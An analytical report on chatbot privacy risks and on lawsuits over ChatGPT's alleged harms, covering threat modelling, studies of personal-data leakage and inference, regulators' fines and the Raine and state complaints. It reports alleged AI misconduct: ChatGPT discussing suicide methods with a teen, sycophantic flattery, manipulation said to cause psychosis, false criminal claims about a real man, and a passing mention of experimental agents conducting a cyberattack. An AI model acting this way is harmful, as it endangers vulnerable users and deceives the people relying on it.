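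OpenAI's safeguards were an unticked checkbox, a line of small print, and the ability to delete a link. Most of this is information for users, which the ISO/IEC guide ranks last among safeguards because people ignore it. Keeping all shared pages out of search engines would have been a safer design, and OpenAI could also have limited each link to chosen recipients or given it an expiry date.

Deleting a page does not delete copies of it, so the remaining risk was high for anyone who had misunderstood. The GDPR requires an organisation to consult its regulator if it cannot reduce a high risk. OpenAI could easily have reduced this one by leaving out the box, which it removed three months later.

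OpenAI has since adopted some of the safer design. According to its *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, shared pages are not intended for search engines, and links from a business or university workspace open only for its members. OpenAI therefore already has a way to restrict readers, but it still doesn't offer one to personal account holders, who are the most likely to be discussing private matters such as their marriage. Users also cannot set an expiry date for their links.

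### LINDDUN's seven threats

Assessors who start with a blank page can easily forget a type of risk. LINDDUN, a method from the Belgian university KU Leuven, helps prevent this by adapting threat modelling, in which security engineers draw how data moves through a system and ask how an attacker could interfere at each point. With LINDDUN, assessors draw the same kind of diagram but check it for seven privacy threats, whose initials form the method's name.

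| Threat | How it could arise with a shared conversation |
|---|---|
| Linking | A reader works out that two chats come from the same person |
| Identifying | A job, a town and an illness together reveal who wrote an unsigned chat |
| Non-repudiation | A critic of the government cannot plausibly deny having written a text |
| Detecting | A search result reveals that a chat about addiction exists, even if the page no longer opens |
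| Data disclosure | Far more people read the chat than the user intended |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | The user misunderstands the box, and the people mentioned cannot object |
| Non-compliance | The company has no legal basis for publishing somebody else's health information |

LINDDUN suits this case because none of the threats requires a break-in. A security review could have approved the sharing feature, since the software sent every page where it was designed to. The method works less well for the model behind the chatbot. An assessor can diagram the flow of data from a shared page to Google, but a trained model has no separate record for each person that someone could find on the diagram and delete.

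### Repeating personal data from training

Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and the models sometimes repeat parts of it. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, measured this with Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public. They selected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet) from the training data. They gave each model the text that came just before each item, up to about a paragraph, and checked whether the model produced the item itself.

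The largest model tested reproduced 13.6 per cent of the items exactly, and the smallest reproduced 2.7 per cent. For email addresses alone, the largest model's rate was nearly 20 per cent. These results are strong evidence that models can complete personal data from their training. They overstate the danger in one respect, because someone who already has the preceding paragraph can usually find the original document too, unless its owner has taken it down.

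A model can also produce correct personal information without having memorised it. One that has just read "Contact Maria Rossi" may guess that her email address begins with "maria.rossi". Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested other models in 32 languages and found that the largest completed only 1.08 per cent of email addresses. The models almost never succeeded when the prompt revealed little of the answer. A correct guess can harm the person as much as a memorised address, but the distinction matters to developers because removing Rossi's address from the training data would not stop the model from guessing it.

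Famous people are more exposed. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures. The model always gave a precise birthday, and it gave a consistent email address in 58 per cent of cases and a consistent home address in 54 per cent. These figures don't measure how often the model leaks private information, because a consistent answer can still be wrong and many celebrities' birthdays are in encyclopedias. But the group included federal judges, for whom one correct home address could be dangerous.

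### Inferring what users never said

A model can also work out private facts that appear nowhere in its training data. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves, for example by age, gender or religion, then asked an open model, Llama 3.3, to infer three traits from the remaining messages.

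The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false guesses and missed cases, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

The country result is the least surprising, because most Brazilians can be identified by their Portuguese and the filter does not seem to have removed every mention of a place. The model was right about the gender of roughly three-quarters of people, but guessing "man" every time would have been right for 66 per cent. The study still shows that deleting what people say about themselves does not make a chat history anonymous.

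Wrong inferences could also hurt people. The model failed to identify half of the women as women, often because they had asked technical questions, and it recognised none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. If a company used such guesses to choose which job advertisements to show, a female engineer could lose out because the model took her for a man, or because it correctly took her for a woman. An assessment that counted only correct inferences as privacy harm would miss the harm from wrong ones.

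### False statements about real people

European privacy law requires personal data to be accurate, so a chatbot's false claim about a real person can be a privacy harm. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, after ChatGPT told him that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number of children, which would have made it more believable to a neighbour.

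In *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4o the names and workplaces of academics and asked for facts about them. In the fastest mode, apparently without a web search, it refused only 10 per cent of the time and offered nearly four facts per person, none of them correct. In slower modes, between 71 and 92 per cent of the facts were correct. Searching the web seems to reduce false statements, but it also makes the chatbot a better tool for looking into somebody's life. The researchers' own agent collected about 70 facts per person, 92 per cent of them correct.

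To prevent leaks of personal information, Ha and colleagues retrain a model with about ten examples that connect a person to an invented birthday or a non-existent address, so that it stops giving the real one. In their tests, this worked better than training the model to forget or refuse. A judge may welcome a false home address, but the method protects privacy by making the model state falsehoods, so a developer should use it only when the person asks.

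### What the European regulators' report changes

According to PPC Land (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, established in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer therefore cannot assume its duties end once it deletes the training files.

The Board's 2025 report on privacy risks in language models, written by the outside expert Isabel Barberá, adapts the DPIA to them. The assessor first establishes whether an organisation runs its own model or sends data to another company's, because that determines who receives what users type. The assessor then looks for risks at each stage, from collecting the training data to producing answers, scores their likelihood and severity, and reviews them again after release. One worked example is a chatbot that answers customers' questions.

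This is a real improvement on treating a chatbot as a database, but it is weak at estimating likelihood. The two tests of email addresses above used different models and prompts, and produced rates of nearly 20 per cent and about 1 per cent for their largest models. A company could honestly cite either figure, so an assessor should test the actual product with the sort of questions its users ask.

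### Italy's cases against Replika and OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against chatbots earlier than most regulators. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In spring 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data, had not informed them properly and had no effective age check. It opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model.

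In March 2023, after a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked OpenAI from processing Italians' data. OpenAI restored the service about a month later with clearer notices and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and for failing to report the fault. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, so the decision's value as a precedent depends on the outcome of any appeal.

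Both cases concerned questions that a company answers at the start of a DPIA, such as what legal basis it has for using the data and whether people know about the use. The Replika case is especially relevant to psychological harm because the authority treated users' fragility as a reason to restrict the use of their data; a companion app collects its most sensitive data from the users it could hurt most.

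### Looking for distress without reading everything

Good privacy practice is to collect little data and delete it early, but a developer that did so could not have produced OpenAI's estimates of suicidal intent or noticed that a user was in danger. Software can do most of the reading, and many people will mind that less than a stranger reading their messages. But it is still surveillance of very private conversations, and a person may have to read the ones the software flags.

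Retention limits are the simplest compromise. A company that deletes conversations after 30 days has less to lose in a data breach and less to hand over to a court. But it cannot see that a teenager has withdrawn from friends over four months, because it has already deleted the earlier conversations. Courts can also override these limits, as in 2025, when a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve even the chats that users had deleted.

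A company can instead delete the conversations and keep summaries. OpenAI's safety notes do something like this for users who have shown signs of serious danger. A short note contains fewer details than a transcript, but they are the most sensitive ones. Someone who stole the notes would have a list of people in crisis without having to search a million transcripts for them. Summaries make sense for a few severe risks, provided the company deletes them on a fixed date and lets users correct them.

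Aggregate analysis protects individuals best. The company counts how many conversations contain a problem and keeps only the totals, which is enough to compare two versions of a model or notice that distress is rising. Totals for small groups can still expose individuals. If a school learns that one of the 12 pupils who used its chatbot last week mentioned suicide, teachers will start guessing which one. The company can withhold these totals or add random noise to them. An error of 20 people hardly matters in a count of 1.2 million, but it is enough to hide any single pupil in a school's total. This also means the school can't use the totals to find a pupil who needs help.

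A developer can therefore use totals for measurement and keep notes only for emergencies, but neither will reveal harm that builds up slowly. Developers could look for such harm with a method like Zaman and Garimella's. Their volunteers agreed to share their complete chat histories for payment and answered a questionnaire about themselves. Researchers could also ask volunteers about their friendships and loneliness several times over a year and compare the answers with their chats. Volunteers may differ from other users, and the friends they write about have not consented to the sharing. But a developer would probably learn more about emotional reliance from a thousand volunteers than from secretly scanning everyone else's chats, and the volunteers would know who was reading theirs.

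## Lawsuits over what OpenAI should have foreseen

Developers assess risks before anyone is hurt, but in a lawsuit a judge or jury decides afterward whether a reasonable developer would have expected the kind of harm that occurred and taken a safer course. Dozens of private plaintiffs and at least ten US states are now asking courts to decide that question about ChatGPT.

The words "this kind of harm" mean that the plaintiffs have to show OpenAI could have expected ChatGPT to make matters worse for some vulnerable users. They don't have to show that it could have foreseen the death of a particular teenager. Similarly, a landlord who leaves a staircase unlit can be liable without being able to predict which tenant will fall, or on which step.

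### What each claim requires

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), dated 1 June, contains ten counts against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The counts include four common kinds of claim, and foreseeability matters differently in each.

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | Role of foreseeability |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, was careless and so caused the injury | Helps to decide whether there was a duty, whether the company was careless and whether the injury is too remote |
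| Design defect | The product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or its risks outweigh its benefits | Covers foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, and risks that a safer design could have reduced |
| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger, and this led to the injury | Usually limits the duty to dangers the company knew about or should have known about |
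| Deceptive claims | A statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Small, because the company need not have foreseen an injury |

Negligence is about conduct. In a well-known test from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, a company is careless if it leaves out a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that alerting parents to a crisis would cost a developer $10 million a year and prevent four serious injuries, which a court values at $5 million each. The expected loss is $20 million, so leaving out the alerts is careless. If they would prevent only one injury, the loss is $5 million and leaving them out is reasonable. Juries rarely do this sum explicitly, and for chatbots nobody could do it well, because nobody knows how often a bad reply leads to an injury.

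Florida brings its design and warning claims under strict liability, which focuses on the product, so it doesn't have to prove that OpenAI was careless. But the state gives little detail about a safer design, arguing that OpenAI could have left out the harmful features and listened to its own scientists. A jury will probably want something more specific, such as a chatbot that refuses to discuss methods of suicide however long the conversation has lasted.

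The deception claims avoid much of this difficulty. Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". If that misled parents, the state can win on this point without proving that ChatGPT caused a death. What OpenAI knew still affects the penalty. Florida law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

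### From Garcia to the coordinated cases in California

An early ruling on such claims came in a case against another company. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, the mother of the fourteen-year-old who died after months of talking to a Character.AI companion, sued Character Technologies and Google in a federal court in Florida. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned alleged defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is constitutionally protected speech.

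The ruling made similar suits look more promising, but it didn't decide whether the app had caused the boy's death. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so a jury is unlikely to decide that question. Courts in California can disagree with the ruling, because it came from a federal trial judge in another state.

The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with their son, discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might have noticed, and helped him with a suicide note. Other families later sued too. In February 2026, OpenAI confirmed that a California court had coordinated a number of mental health cases into one proceeding. One judge can now handle the questions the cases share, but each plaintiff still has to prove what happened in their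 own case.

On 14 October 2026, lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents the plaintiffs, describes three of them. Mathias Habib was 15 and had no history of mental health problems. His family alleges that ChatGPT brought up philosophy unprompted, and that within three months these discussions had persuaded him that life was suffering and that death would free him. Mariah Hill longed to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Garrett Works wanted a reliable source of information. Both say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which they are recovering.

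These accounts come from only one side. If the Habib family's account is accurate, the case would be a severe example of interaction harm. Software that looks for explicit signs of suicidal intent might have found nothing in the early conversations, because they were about philosophy.

Some private suits concern harms other than those to mental health. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. A class action from October concerns the collection of children's data.

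### The states' suits

Also on 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints, which the same outside lawyers helped to bring. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent and used flattery and imitation of human feeling to keep people talking.

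The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and to award penalties and damages. Some also want limits on self-improving AI models unless a developer can show that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That demand seems only distantly related to the injuries in the complaints, and a judge could easily reject it while granting the rest.

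The states have good reason to concentrate on consumer protection law. The same approach won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a reposted news report. Texas brought a similar suit against OpenAI and Altman nine days later, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes. (California's suit of November 2026 concerns a cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental agents.)

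As of early December 2026, no court seems to have decided whether OpenAI is liable in any of these cases, and none appears to have a firm trial date. Judges in at least ten states will consider many of the same claims, so they may well reach different conclusions.

### What Florida offers as proof of knowledge

Florida's complaint has a section on what OpenAI and Altman knew. Its evidence falls into several groups, and some of it is much better than the rest.

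In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the earliest document about the product itself, OpenAI acknowledges that the model may give "advice on committing crimes" when it receives unsafe input. This is good evidence that OpenAI knew of the general hazard, but it is hard to use as evidence of concealment because the company published the report. The state's better argument is that parents don't read technical reports, so the report was no substitute for a warning in the product.

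Florida also alleges that OpenAI moved the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o up to the day before a Google release and cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. One employee told reporters that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The team responsible for the tests later admitted that the process had been "squeezed".

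If true, this would help Florida show carelessness, but it would help less with causation. The rushed team was assessing catastrophic risks, and another three months of those tests might have revealed nothing about how the model treated a suicidal sixteen-year-old. The plaintiffs need to show that a reasonable review would have included conversations like his.

Staff warnings have a similar weakness. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team, wrote when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Florida also alleges that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to that team's work on controlling advanced AI and delivered 1 to 2 per cent. Both statements concern the company's priorities, and the second concerns a different danger, so neither shows that anyone had warned about emotional reliance.

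The state also relies on OpenAI's admission that an update to GPT-4o produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous", and connects it with the model that Adam Raine used. However, Raine died on 11 April 2025, before OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April. Altman has said that the version from late March was also too flattering, so the argument may survive, but the state will need evidence about the version Raine used.

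Finally, Florida cites published research, including the month-long trial in which people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. OpenAI helped run the trial, so it knew the result. But because participants chose how long to talk, the result is better evidence that OpenAI had reason to investigate than that ChatGPT caused harm.

Florida did not cite OpenAI's estimate that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. That estimate would make it very hard to call such conversations unforeseeable. But OpenAI published it in October 2025, after Raine and several of the other people in the complaint had died, so plaintiffs in those cases need to find out what the company had measured earlier.

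Much of Florida's account of OpenAI's management comes from journalism, above all a New Yorker article from April 2026. Internal documents could strengthen or weaken that account considerably. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that on 12 June a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy, how it keeps users engaged, and how ChatGPT treats minors. Employees have described a Slack channel where staff discussed GPT-4o's flattery before the April update. If those messages exist and investigators obtain them, they would be far more specific evidence of what OpenAI knew about sycophancy before the update than anything in Florida's complaint.

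### OpenAI's answers

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has said that its models repeatedly encouraged the people in these cases to seek real-world help, including from mental health professionals. In November 2025, the company answered the Raine family's suit by telling the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used it.

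This is a serious argument about causation. Many people in despair talk to ChatGPT, some of them will die by suicide, and the conversation may have made no difference. A plaintiff has to show that it did, probably by going through the messages one by one with expert witnesses. But 100 referrals also suggest that the software detected the danger 100 times. They help OpenAI argue that ChatGPT did not cause the death, but make it harder to argue that the death was unforeseeable.

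OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. The company attributed the death at least partly to Adam's misuse of the product, including use it called unforeseeable.

The last part is unconvincing. Teenagers predictably ignore age rules, and a company that forbids people to discuss self-harm with its product evidently expects that some of them will. By the ISO/IEC guide's standard, both were foreseeable misuse that the developer should have included in its assessment. The terms may still matter, because California law allows a jury to divide the blame between the user and the company and reduce the damages by the user's share.

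OpenAI's position is stronger where a user meant to hurt other people. A gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University in April 2025. Florida alleges that he had asked ChatGPT how many people he would need to kill to become notorious, when the student union was busiest and how his handgun worked. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

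American courts are usually reluctant to hold a company liable for someone else's crime. Students ask every day when the union is busy, and gun owners ask about their guns, but the first question is unusual. OpenAI could foresee that someone would eventually ask all three, but it is harder to say what a reasonable developer would do next. Refusing to answer would have few drawbacks, while calling the police about every alarming conversation would produce many false reports.

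In response to the eight states, OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers, and said that "no system can be perfect". That is true, and the law doesn't require perfection, but the response offers little to people who were hurt before those features existed. In February OpenAI had also asked the public to reserve judgement because early filings often leave out important circumstances. That was a fair request, since a complaint selects the worst messages from what may be thousands of pages.

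### A harm that Meta considered in writing

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI mostly have to infer what the company expected, but Meta put its expectations in writing. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed romantic or sensual conversation with a child. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, called the passages allowing this erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

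Attorneys general from 44 states wrote to Meta and other AI companies within two weeks. According to the Iowa Attorney General's announcement of the letter, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025), the rules had authorised flirting and romantic role play with children as young as eight.

A better method for finding hazards would not have prevented this, because Meta's staff had already identified the situation, discussed what to allow, and set the limit in the wrong place. The rules reportedly banned some sexual descriptions of young children, so they had clearly thought about the risk. Several departments reviewed the document, but people who work for the same company can agree on something that almost any parent would reject.

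In court, a document like this would largely settle whether the company had foreseen the conversations, though not whether a particular child was harmed. A rival whose chatbots behaved the same way, but whose staff had never written any rules, would leave much less evidence, so a company lawyer might draw the uncomfortable lesson that writing rules down adds legal risk.

### Do developers have a reason not to look?

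The danger of that lesson is central to Sunayana Rane's argument in *The Foreseeability Paradox*. Rane argues that people predict one another's behaviour from shared experience, and that this fails with AI because it can sound human while behaving in very unhuman ways. A mother can roughly predict what a babysitter would say to a despairing child, but not what a chatbot will say after three months of conversation. The developer could find out, given time and money, but has the least incentive to do so because what it learns may delay a product or help somebody sue.

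Rane therefore thinks responsibility should depend on what each party knew, or could have known, about the system's tendencies. This would usually favour users over developers, and it weakens the familiar defence that the user should have prevented the harm. Rane cites a Florida case over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, but slightly overstates the result by saying that the jury was not persuaded when Tesla blamed the driver. In August 2025 the jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to Tesla, which still faced damages of more than $200 million.

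The argument applies better to measuring harms than to identifying them. Outsiders had described flattering chatbots and dependent users years before these lawsuits, so identifying those harms required no internal research. But only OpenAI could measure how often they occurred in ChatGPT. It did some of that work and published it, so the incentive to stay ignorant is not overwhelming. However, Florida now cites one of those studies against the company, which may strengthen that incentive for other developers.

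One reply to Rane is that ignorance doesn't protect a company, because it can also be liable for dangers it should have known about. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, an asbestos case from 1973, a US appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. Whether this removes the incentive not to test depends on how often plaintiffs can prove what a test would have found.

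Suppose that a chatbot injures 100 people, each with a claim worth $5 million:

- If the developer runs no tests and each plaintiff has a 20 per cent chance of winning, it expects to pay $100 million.
- If it tests, finds the hazard and fixes it, 40 people are injured and it expects to pay $40 million. The fix also makes the chatbot less popular, which costs $80 million, for a total of $120 million.
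- If it tests and then ignores the result, each plaintiff's chance rises to 60 per cent and it expects to pay $300 million.

Not testing is the cheapest choice here. If courts treated the failure to test as negligence and each plaintiff's chance of winning rose to 50 per cent, not testing would cost $250 million, and the developer would do better to test and fix the problem. So the reply is right in principle, but it only works if judges and juries are willing to punish a company for failing to run a test. Persuading them should be fairly easy for sycophancy, since Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. It will be much harder for harm that builds up over months, because no accepted test for it exists.

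Legislators could also protect companies that look for problems. Under a US law from 2005, hospitals can send analyses of their mistakes to patient safety organisations, and people who sue generally can't use those analyses, although they can still use the patient's medical records. Many American courts refuse to treat a later safety improvement as proof that the earlier product was at fault, so that companies aren't afraid to make one.

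Similar protection for AI developers would probably reveal more problems, but a broad version would hide the documents that grieving families need most. A narrow version seems better. It could cover reports that a company sends to a shared safety body, but leave the conversations, the test results and the decision to launch available to the court. Meta's chatbot rules would get no protection, because they were instructions for the product, not an investigation of what had gone wrong.

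The remaining reply is that a law can require the tests, as medical device rules already do for some products. Rane supports this, along with public disclosure of the results. Rane would also have courts presume that AI should not make decisions where people could easily be harmed. A developer could rebut this presumption by publishing a full analysis of the model's behaviour, releasing data that others can check, and having independent testers try the model on a representative sample of real uses.

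Legally required testing deals with the incentive most directly, because a company can't save money by skipping it. But a company may then test only what the law names, and legislators are unlikely to name a harm before it has hurt people. Rane's representative sample would help, because a sample of real use would include lonely teenagers even if nobody had thought to list them. The testers would first have to learn how people really use the chatbot, and much of that evidence is in conversations that users thought were private.
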